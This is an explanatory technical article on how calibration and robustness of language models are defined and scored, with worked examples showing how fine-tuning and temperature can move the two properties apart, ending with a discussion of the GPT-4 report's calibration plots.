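# Calibration and robustness in language models, and why fine-tuning can move them in opposite directions

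## What calibration and robustness measure, and how each is scored

Calibration and robustness measure how far one can rely on a language model. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. A model is robust if it still behaves correctly when conditions change, for example when a question is reworded, the data is of an unfamiliar kind, a tool breaks or someone attacks the model. Both properties are distinct from accuracy. Two models that each get 90% of questions right can still differ in whether they are less confident on the 10% they get wrong, and in whether they get the same 90% right after the questions are reworded.

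Calibration and robustness can both change when developers fine-tune a model, which means further training a model that only predicts text to make it a useful assistant. Fine-tuning often doesn't move the two properties in the same direction. Understanding why requires knowing how a model arrives at probabilities, what each training stage does, and how researchers score each property.

### From raw scores to answers

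A language model reads a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word) a raw score for coming next. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. With zᵢ for the raw score of token i, and T for a setting called the temperature, the formula is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with raw scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature T = 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top token's probability rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at T = 2. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) show in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that as T approaches 0, the top option's probability approaches 1, and as T grows, the probability of each of K options approaches 1/K. At any temperature in between, the options keep the same order. Any change that moves probability onto the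 option a model already favours, whether it comes from temperature or training, is a form of sharpening.

A decoding method then chooses a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so at T = 1 the second token in the example turns up about one time in four. Changing the temperature alters the confidence under both methods, but it affects the text only under sampling. A researcher testing whether rewording changed an answer has to rule out the possibility that the answers differ only because of random sampling. Most rewording studies therefore use greedy decoding, while measuring how often repeated runs agree requires sampling.

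### The training stages

Developers produce a base model in the longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, this stage took about 47 of 56 days of training, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025). A base model only continues text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then moves on to governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Guo and colleagues note that the training loss at this stage reaches its minimum, in expectation, only when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. This gives some reason to expect a good base model to be calibrated about what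 text comes next, which is not quite the same as being calibrated about what is true.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers keep the same loss but train on example answers to instructions, formatted as conversations. A base model asked for the capital of France may continue with more questions about capitals, but after SFT it answers "Paris". Lambert puts the amount of data at roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established the approach in 2022, and about a million for Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024.

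Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices with a single number per answer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn a high reward. The objective is

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward, π the model in training and π₀ the model it started from. The KL term measures how far the two models' probabilities lie apart, and β sets the price of straying. For Lambert, preference tuning is largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify. What the objective lacks is any term that ties the probability of an answer to the rate at which such answers are right. The KL penalty holds the model near its old probabilities, calibrated or not,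 and the reward pulls it towards whatever people preferred.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in May 2023, solves the same problem as RLHF without a separate reward model. Developers use the preference pairs to directly raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. DPO is much cheaper than RLHF, and from late 2023 it became the usual way to tune open models on preferences, which is why so many of the experiments that outsiders can run involve it.

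Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final number matches the known solution or the code passes its tests. Tülu 3 introduced the name and used the method on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, used it on a far larger scale and made it famous. The training signal in RLVR does depend on correctness, but a simple right-or-wrong check gives the same reward to a lucky guess as to a well-founded answer.

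Developers combine these stages in different orders, and comparing a base model with its finished version cannot show which stage caused a change. Some open projects release a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every stage. Ettinger and colleagues took OLMo 3 through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, and also released variants that went straight from the base model to RLVR. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses such checkpoints from OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO. By 2026 several developers were also training separate specialist models and then distilling them into one, so the three-stage description simplifies how the newest systems are trained.

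### What calibration means, and where the confidence comes from

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition

P( answer is right | confidence = p ) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

If a model is calibrated, eighty of every hundred answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration describes many answers together, so a single confident mistake doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated. Calibration alone also doesn't make a model useful. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a set of pictures, half of dogs and half of cats. A model that outputs 0.5 for every picture is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish dogs from cats.

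The definition takes a language model's confidence as given, but there is no single way to measure it. Researchers get the number from three sources.

One is the model's own token probabilities. In a multiple-choice test this can be as simple as the probability of the letter chosen. For a longer answer, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, multiply the probabilities of the tokens in turn:

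p(y | x) = Πₜ p( yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

When confidence is the product of an answer's token probabilities, long answers get low confidence merely because they are long. A common correction takes the n-th root of the product for an answer of n tokens. Four tokens at 0.9 each give a confidence of 0.66 without the correction and 0.90 with it. Models compute token probabilities without being asked to state their confidence, which is an advantage, but many commercial services do not show them.

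Stated confidence is how sure a model says it is when prompted, usually as a percentage. This measure works with any chatbot and is what users see, but the number may hardly vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

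To measure confidence by agreement between runs, a researcher asks the model the same question ten times. If seven runs give the same answer, the confidence is 0.7. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes the intuition that a confident model should give stable answers across repeated runs. However, a model can repeat the same mistake in all ten runs, and the method multiplies the compute needed for every question.

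Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that such signals are not interchangeable, since a model can have calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse. They also count hedging and refusals as signals, which readers notice but which are hard to quantify. In practice the categories overlap. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the "token probability" comes from the digits of the model's stated confidence, and the "self-consistency" score is the average stated confidence among the runs that agree. A result labelled "calibration" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which number was used.

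### Three scores on the same ten answers

Ten invented answers show how the main scores work. Six are right, for an accuracy of 0.60, but the model's average confidence is 0.72, so it is overconfident by 0.12 overall.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | right | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.95 | right | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.95 | wrong | 0.9025 |
| D | 0.85 | right | 0.0225 |
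| E | 0.75 | right | 0.0625 |
| F | 0.75 | wrong | 0.5625 |
| G | 0.65 | right | 0.1225 |
| H | 0.55 | wrong | 0.3025 |
| I | 0.45 | right | 0.3025 |
| J | 0.35 | wrong | 0.1225 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the score that most papers report. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

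ECE = Σₘ ( |Bₘ| / N ) · | acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ) |

Here Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m and N is the number of answers. The calculation below uses five bins of equal width, the lowest of which is empty.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | J | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.035 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | H, I | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
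| 0.6 to 0.8 | E, F, G | 0.717 | 0.667 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | A, B, C, D | 0.925 | 0.750 | 0.175 | 0.070 |

The ECE is 0.12. Plotting accuracy against confidence for the same bins gives a reliability diagram, in which a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal and an overconfident model's points fall below it. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% in one image classifier and reduced it to 1.3% by fitting a single temperature on held-out data, which did not change any of the classifier's top answers.

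The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ ( pᵢ − yᵢ )²

The last column of the first table adds up to 2.405, so the Brier score is 0.2405. Lower is better, as with ECE. More than a third of the total comes from answer C, the confident mistake.

Discrimination is the chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one, and its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

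AUROC = P( confidence of a right answer > confidence of a wrong answer )

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 14 of them, the wrong one does in 7, and 3 are ties. The usual convention counts a tie as half, which gives 15.5/24, or 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict inequality, so ties count as zero and the same answers score 0.58. This choice can change the score a good deal when models state their confidence, because stated confidence tends to cluster on a few round numbers and produce ties.

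If all ten confidences were instead 0.60, the model's overall accuracy, every answer would fall in one bin, average confidence would equal accuracy, and the ECE would be zero. This is a perfect score, but the confidences would no longer give any information about which answers to trust. AUROC would reflect that loss by dropping to 0.5 (or to 0 under the strict count), because every pair would be tied.

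The Brier score of this constant model is 0.24, almost exactly the same as the original's. Kumar and colleagues break the Brier score into the squared calibration error plus a second term, which is small when the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With each confidence level taken separately, the two terms are about 0.124 and 0.117 in the original table, and 0 and 0.24 for the constant model. The scores are therefore nearly equal even though the original model is badly calibrated but somewhat informative, while the constant model is calibrated but uninformative. The Brier score's great advantage over ECE is that its expected value is best when a model reports the true probability that each answer is right, so a model that can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones always gets a worse expected score by reporting the average.

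AUROC has the opposite limitation, because it depends only on how the confidences are ranked. Adding 0.05 to every confidence in the original table leaves the ranking and the AUROC of 0.65 unchanged, but raises the ECE from 0.12 to 0.17 and the Brier score from 0.2405 to 0.255. An experiment that reports only AUROC can therefore miss a large, uniform rise in overconfidence. This hardly matters to someone who uses the ranking only to send the least certain tenth of answers to a human checker, but it matters very much to someone who reads "95%" and acts on it.

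### Why the bins change the result

The ECE of 0.12 depends on using five bins. The same ten answers give an ECE of 0.16 with two bins and 0.33 with ten.

Answer H has confidence 0.55 and is wrong, while answer I has confidence 0.45 and is right. Their average confidence and their accuracy are both 0.50, so in a shared bin their errors cancel. In separate bins, each contributes a gap of 0.55. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the binned error can never exceed the true calibration error but may fall far below it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the then-customary 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02 for a recalibrated classifier, when the true error was at least twice that.

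Finer bins don't solve the problem when there are few answers. If a perfectly calibrated model has two answers in a bin, each at confidence 0.5, then half the time both are right or both are wrong, and the bin shows a gap of 0.5 by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance gaps never cancel across bins. *V-ECE* (2026) makes the general point that sampling noise keeps the binned estimate above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) describes the resulting trade-off, in which more bins give more detail but leave too few answers in each. The 0.33 above is mostly this kind of noise, because five of the seven occupied bins hold a single answer.

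Researchers know about these problems but still use binning, which *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) calls the most widely used estimate. The problems make ECE values from different papers hard to compare. A change in ECE between two versions of one model, scored on the same questions with the same bins, is much safer to interpret, at least when it is large.

### Four things that "robustness" can mean

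Robustness has no single definition because it depends on what changes.

The mildest change is to the wording or layout of a question. Robustness to rewording is called prompt stability. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that changing only the layout of a prompt could shift LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on the same task by up to 76 points. This was the largest gap they found, on a model that is now old, using prompts with a handful of worked examples. But the sensitivity persisted in larger models and after instruction tuning.

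A model may also meet new kinds of data, such as questions from a field or source unlike those in its training. Because the questions differ, researchers cannot match them one to one and instead compare averages over whole datasets. This change can make a model's confidence less reliable as well as lower its accuracy. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, the starting model's ECE, with confidence pooled over repeated runs, was 17.6% on data like that used in training and 30.5% on unfamiliar data. The temperature repair described above may also fail on unfamiliar data, since Guo and colleagues assume that the fitting and test data come from the same source.

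Faults in the working environment affect agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. For example, a tool may time out or return garbage. Rabanser and colleagues test these faults separately from harmless changes, such as reordered data fields or a renamed parameter, reasoning that a good agent should recover from faults and that harmless changes should barely affect it.

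Deliberate attack differs from all of these because somebody chooses the input to make the model fail. Good average behaviour under natural variation offers little protection, since the attacker searches for exceptions. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their scope, so a high robustness score in their sense does not measure how well a model resists them.

Some tests fall between the categories. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, added a false health claim to the prompt, with a warning that no evidence supports it. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points across four small models. When they replaced medical terms with everyday ones, it fell by 1.4 points. The models were thus fairly robust to plain wording but much less robust to misleading context, a difference that a single "robustness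 score" would not have shown.

### Scoring robustness

Worst-case accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model gets every variant of it right. With 1[…] equal to 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise,

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ 1[ variant j of question i is right ]

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call this worst-case accuracy "reliable capability". They compare it with average accuracy over the variants and with best-case accuracy, which requires a right answer on only one variant. Adding variants can lower the worst-case score but never raise it. If a model had an independent 0.95 probability of being right on each wording, its worst-case accuracy over ten wordings would be 0.60. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of variants. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of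 Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to open-ended requests, using eleven wordings of each request and measuring win rate against a reference model instead of accuracy.

The accuracy ratio compares two averages:

accuracy ratio = min( accuracy under the change / normal accuracy, 1 )

Rabanser and colleagues use this form for faults, environment changes and rewording. The score is capped at 1, so a model gets no credit for doing better under the change. Because the score is a ratio, a fall from 90% to 81% counts the same as a fall from 20% to 18%.

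The flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer changes:

flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ answer to original i ≠ answer to changed i ]

Zhao and Yang use that version, which also counts switches from one wrong answer to another. Other authors count only changes between right and wrong. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of medical models that read images and text, is stricter. It records a flip if any of several paraphrases changes the answer, so its rates also tend to rise with the number of paraphrases.

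Three invented models show how much these scores can differ. Each model answers ten questions, both in their original wording and in one rewording. R means right and W means wrong.

| Model and wording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, original | R | R | R | R | R | R | W | W | W | W |
| Alpha, reworded | W | W | W | R | R | R | R | R | R | W |
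| Beta, original | R | R | R | R | R | R | W | W | W | W |
| Beta, reworded | R | R | R | R | R | W | W | W | W | W |
| Gamma, original | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | W |
| Gamma, reworded | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | W | W | W |

With a flip counted as a change between right and wrong, the scores come out like this:

| Model | Accuracy ratio | Flip rate | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
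| Alpha | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Beta | 0.83 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gamma | 0.78 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Alpha has a perfect ratio because rewording turns three of its right answers wrong and three of its wrong answers right, but its answers are by far the least stable. Beta's answers flip least, partly because it is consistently wrong on four questions. Gamma has the worst ratio, but most people would still choose it because it gets seven questions right however they are worded. Worst-case accuracy depends much more than the other two scores on whether a model is right in the first place.

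Real models can behave like Alpha. Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models paraphrased versions of four question sets, using greedy decoding so that random sampling could not change the answers. Average accuracy usually changed by 5 percentage points or less, but on up to 23% of the questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across the paraphrases. On TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), the small open model Qwen-3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9% by both measures, but the two results differed on 23.1% of the questions.

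People who checked the paraphrases agreed that 92% to 98% of them meant exactly the same thing as the original questions, so a few of the changes may be legitimate. The grading on the two factual question sets also includes a third label, "not attempted". On one of these sets, SimpleQA, the same Qwen model was right about 1% of the time but still had a mismatch of 21.8%. Nearly all of that must come from switching between a wrong answer and no answer, which is a kind of instability, but not the loss of a correct answer.

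In an even starker case, *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports that a medical model for images and text reached 78.7% accuracy on a set of chest X-rays but flipped on 74% of its predictions under rewording. Conversely, models with the same flip rate can lose different amounts of accuracy, because a flip from one wrong answer to another doesn't lower accuracy. In Zhao and Yang, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano both flipped on about 19.5% of questions under false health claims, but one lost 6 accuracy points and the other 8. This is weak evidence, because with 300 questions per model the two-point difference amounts to six answers.

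### What each score needs

A calibration score requires a confidence and a right-or-wrong label for each answer. One pass through a test supplies both, unless confidence is measured by agreement among repeated answers, which takes several passes. A robustness score requires paired inputs, either the same question in its original and changed forms or at least the same kind of task under two conditions. Worst-case accuracy and the accuracy ratio also require the labels, but researchers can measure the basic flip rate without them, even on questions whose answers nobody knows.

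The robustness formulas above don't use confidence, and the calibration formulas use only one version of each question, so the two scores need not move together and a developer cannot infer one with certainty from the other. Many developers publish neither. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration score, although most of those benchmarks already provide what is needed to calculate one. Few evaluations score both properties on the same models, but Stanford's HELM suite does so for language models, and Rabanser and colleagues do so for agents.

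## A worked example: one change to a model that moves the two scores apart

A single change to a model can move its calibration score without moving its robustness score, or the reverse. Two invented models, with numbers chosen for convenience, illustrate this. In both, the accuracy of the top answer on the standard wording stays fixed, so a change in accuracy can't explain the results.

### Halving the temperature

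The first model answers one type of four-option question. It always assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to the options. These match the true frequencies, so the option it rates most probable is right 60% of the time, and the model's ECE is 0.

Now suppose a developer halves the temperature from 1 to 0.5. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give a formula for the new probabilities that needs only the old ones:

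pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2. The squares of the four probabilities are 0.36, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.42, gives 0.857, 0.095, 0.024 and 0.024. The top option is still right 60% of the time, but the model's confidence in it is now 0.857, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.257 and the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.306. Raising the temperature to T = 2 instead would lower the top probability to 0.418 and make the model underconfident by 0.182.

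Under greedy decoding, changing the temperature doesn't change any answers because, as Guo and colleagues note, it never changes which option ranks first. This holds for reworded questions as well as the originals, so accuracy, worst-case accuracy, the accuracy ratio and every version of the flip rate stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among all methods that adjust the raw scores by a linear formula, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes the top answer.

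Sampling gives a different picture. The chance that two independent runs choose the same option is the sum of the squared probabilities:

P( two runs agree ) = Σᵢ pᵢ²

Suppose a researcher samples one answer to the original question and one to a reworded version, and the rewording has no effect on the model's probabilities. The two answers would match with probability 0.42 at the old temperature and 0.745 at the new one, so the share that differ would fall from 58% to about 25%. The model would seem much more robust, when it has only become less random. Its accuracy would also seem to improve, from 42% to 54%, because the sampled answer is more often the model's most probable one.

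Lowering the temperature is certain to raise agreement only when the model makes a single choice, such as picking a letter. Developers apply temperature to each token separately, and Mattei and Loureiro show that over a longer text a lower temperature can make the output less predictable. In their example, the model chooses between two first tokens that are almost equally likely. After the very slightly more likely one, the second token is a coin toss, while after the other it is nearly certain. Lowering the temperature makes the model pick the more likely first token more often, so more runs reach the coin toss. Over part of the temperature range, this adds more uncertainty than the lower temperature removes elsewhere.

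An experiment on real models shows the same separation. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested six open models on French multiple-choice questions with typos, missing accents or missing apostrophes. They fitted one temperature for each model on clean questions and applied it to the altered ones. On the more heavily altered questions, the ECE of Gemma-3-4B fell from 24.2% to 5.6%, while its accuracy stayed at 61.07%. The other five models also became better calibrated with no change in accuracy. Correcting the same questions with a spelling tool instead raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy to 61.70% but barely changed its ECE, which was 24.3%. Each fix improved only one of the two scores, though the accuracy gain was small, partly because the typos had lowered accuracy only slightly.

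### Adding noise from rewording

Changing the temperature rescales a model's raw scores without changing how the prompt affects them. Fine-tuning can also change the prompt's effect, so the second model includes that change.

This model chooses between two options. The margin m is the raw score of its favourite option minus the raw score of the other. With two options, the softmax formula reduces to

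confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

Suppose the margin is 1 on every question, which makes the model's confidence 73%. If the favourite is also right 73% of the time, the model is calibrated.

Rewording a question shifts the raw scores, and with them the margin. Treat this shift as random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The answer flips when the noise pushes the margin below zero, which happens with probability

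P( flip ) = Φ( −m / σ )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With m = 1 and σ = 1, about 16% of answers flip.

The table shows the effect of changing the margin, the noise or both. ECE is calculated on the standard wording. The last column gives worst-case accuracy over the standard wording and one rewording, assuming right and wrong answers are equally likely to flip.

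| Model | Margin | Noise | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Flip rate | Right on both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% | 0 | 16% | 62% |
| Noise halves | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 73% | 0 | 2% | 71% |
| Noise doubles | 1 | 2 | 73% | 73% | 0 | 31% | 51% |
| Margin doubles | 2 | 1 | 88% | 73% | 0.15 | 2% | 71% |
| Margin and noise double | 2 | 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.15 | 16% | 62% |
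| Margin doubles, noise quadruples | 2 | 4 | 88% | 73% | 0.15 | 31% | 51% |

Either score can change while the other score and accuracy on the standard wording stay the same. Changing only the noise changes the flip rate but not calibration. Doubling both the margin and the noise makes the model overconfident by 15 points but leaves its flip rate at 16%.

The three models with a doubled margin are equally overconfident, but compared with the starting model, one is steadier, one is just as steady and one is less steady. Their steadiness differs because robustness depends on how the margin compares with the noise, whereas calibration depends on how it compares with accuracy. Predicting the flip rate after fine-tuning therefore requires knowing how the noise changed as well as how the model's confidence changed.

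A larger margin can also improve calibration. If the starting model had been right 88% of the time, its 73% confidence would have been too low, and doubling the margin would have made it calibrated. With the noise unchanged, its flip rate would also have fallen, so both scores would have improved.

Halving the temperature corresponds to the row in which margin and noise both double, because dividing all raw scores by 0.5 doubles the gap between the options and every shift that rewording causes.

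Margins vary across real questions, and the spread affects the flip rate. Suppose one calibrated model has a margin of 0.2 on half of its questions and 3 on the other half, while another has a margin of 1.1 on all of them. Both have an average confidence of 75%. With σ = 1, the flip rate is 21% for the mixed model and 14% for the uniform one, because nearly all of the mixed model's flips come from the questions with a margin of 0.2. Yu and colleagues found that, in all six of their models, right answers were most likely to turn wrong in the quarter of questions where the top two options had started closest together.

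### How well the noise model fits

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) gives the exact condition for a flip in language models: the top token changes if and only if some competitor gains more on it than the gap that separated them. The paper studies disturbances from numerical rounding, but the condition doesn't depend on the cause. The assumptions that could fail are that the noise is normally distributed and that its size is unrelated to the margin.

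Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested the same formula on reward models. Their noise came from quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. They compared each model's choices between pairs of answers before and after quantization to 4 bits. In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, the formula predicted more flipped choices than occurred, typically by 20% to 45%. At least 89% of the flips fell where the original margin was less than twice the noise. The ratio of noise to margin also explained why quantization flipped more choices in small models. Under one method, the noise was 0.34 times the spread of the margins in a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and 6.8% of its choices flipped. In an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the noise was 0.10 times the spread, and 1.2% flipped.

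The formula did worse on language models that Shewale and colleagues prompted to pick the better of two answers. For one, Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, and 37.6% did. Many of the flips came at margins of three to five times the noise, where a normal distribution would produce almost none. A chatbot answering questions is closer to these prompted judges than to a reward model, so the percentages in the table above are not forecasts for real systems. The argument for independence depends only on the flip condition and the fact that margin and noise can change separately.

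Noise from rewording can be large. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) put 500 questions from each of several datasets into 12 prompt templates with the same meaning. In the models they tested, none larger than 4 billion parameters, the choice of template typically moved the raw scores more than the choice of question did. In Llama 3.2 3B, they also found that the internal representations of two equivalent prompts moved further apart from layer to layer. When they forced the representations to match at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to the wording. So the noise arises partly from the model's own processing, which fine-tuning changes.

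### The same ratio in a formal guarantee

Research on image classifiers has turned the comparison of margin and noise into a theorem. In place of random noise it uses a worst case, the Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that the scores can move for each unit of change in the input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that if L is known, no change to the input smaller than

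r = m / (√2 · L)

can alter the classifier's answer, with distances measured in the ordinary Euclidean way. A classifier with a margin of 10 and an L of 100 has a guaranteed radius of 0.07. One with a margin of 1 and an L of 1 has a radius of 0.71, so its guarantee is ten times as strong although its margin is a tenth as large.

*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to temperature. Dividing the scores by T divides both m and L by T, so r does not change. Temperature can therefore calibrate a classifier but cannot make it more robust. Training can do both, because it can change the margin and the sensitivity by different amounts. When Chiron and colleagues trained image classifiers under different limits on L, calibration was best at a limit of about 32. When they trained a classifier with a limit of 1 and only rescaled its scores afterwards, the best factor was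 about 1.85. Loosening the limit during training had therefore done more than enlarge the scores. They attribute most of the difference to the much lower accuracy of the classifier trained with a limit of 1.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to chatbots. It covers small changes to numerical inputs such as pixels, but rewording a prompt may change a model's numerical input a lot. Language models also rely on standard attention layers, which lack the fixed limit on sensitivity that other common layers have.

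### A constant answer and a keyword

Brau and colleagues add that a model guaranteed to be stable can still be wrong, since a confidently wrong model may stay that way however the input changes. A constant model, which can be calibrated but useless, is also perfectly stable if it always gives the same answer. In an example from *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), seven of ten pictures show cats, and a model answers "cat" every time with 0.7 confidence, so its ECE is 0. Its answer doesn't depend on the picture, so altering a picture can't change it. Its flip rate is therefore also 0, and its worst-case accuracy is 0.7. On a new collection with only three cats in ten, its answers would be just as stable, but its ECE would be 0.4.

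A model that relies on a keyword is more useful and harder to detect. SNLI is a large set of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. According to figures in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), the correct label is "contradiction" for 84% of the pairs whose second sentence contains "sleeping", and for 93% of those with "Nobody". Suppose a model answers "contradiction" with 84% confidence whenever the second sentence contains "sleeping". It is perfectly calibrated on these pairs and robust to any rewording that keeps the word.

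Replacing "is sleeping" with "is taking a nap" keeps the meaning but removes the cue. If the model then defaults to "neither" with a confidence of one third, all its answers change. At most 16% are now right, so it is also overconfident by at least 17 points. No one could have predicted this from its original calibration score. Researchers have measured how much fine-tuned classifiers rely on cues like these.

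Checking calibration separately on each source of data can also expose the problem, without any rewording. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical classifier that gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of being ill. In one hospital 85% of such patients are ill, and in another 95% are. If each hospital contributes the same number of these patients, 90% of them are ill overall, and the classifier looks calibrated. But it is off by five points in each hospital, which suggests that it relies on something that differs between them, such as the marks that technicians leave on X-rays.

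Wald and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of linear models, a model calibrated in enough different settings cannot rely on such cues at all. The number of settings must be more than twice the number of misleading features, and the settings must differ in a suitably general way. Calibration and robustness are therefore not independent under every definition, because calibration across many settings is itself a form of robustness. A good calibration score on a single test set does not show that a model avoids misleading features.

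## GPT-4 and an early Anthropic assistant: accuracy held, calibration fell

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning can harm calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They compare the GPT-4 base model with GPT-4 after post-training, which included RLHF, on part of MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The base model's ECE was 0.007 and the post-trained model's was 0.074, about ten times as high. The two versions scored almost the same on a set of exams. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the plots as an exception, an example that later model reports did not follow.

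### What the GPT-4 plots show

OpenAI used the probability the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D, so every question supplies four entries, one of them right. The plots are reliability diagrams, which show how often the entries in each probability bin were right. The base model's bars follow the diagonal closely, but the post-trained model's stray from it in the pattern typical of sharpening. Options with high probabilities were right less often than those probabilities implied, and options with low probabilities were right more often.

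Miscalibration in such a plot must appear on both sides of the diagonal, because confidence and accuracy both average 25% over all entries: the four probabilities for each question add up to about 1, and one option in four is right. Overconfidence in the upper bins therefore comes with an equal amount of underconfidence in the lower ones.

Counting all four options also gives a smaller ECE than counting only the chosen answers. In the earlier worked example, the four-option model with its temperature halved has an ECE of 0.257 if only the top option counts, but 0.129 if all four do. OpenAI doesn't report how overconfident GPT-4 was in its chosen answers, but if its errors had the same form, an ECE of 0.074 would mean it was overconfident by about 15 points.

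The exam scores come from the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including law school admission tests, Advanced Placement (AP) school exams and sommelier tests. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed much more. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. In all, 13 scores rose and 15 fell. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because several exams are short. On the AMC 12, a mathematics contest with 25 questions, a rise from 20% to 32% is only three more right answers.

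In the exams, GPT-4 wrote an explanation before choosing a letter, whereas the calibration plots use the probabilities it assigned to the letters. OpenAI doesn't report how accurate the two versions were on the MMLU questions in the plots, so a change in accuracy on those questions could in principle explain some of the rise in ECE. The plots also can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of any supervised fine-tuning before it. Accuracy did not stay level on every test, since RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA.

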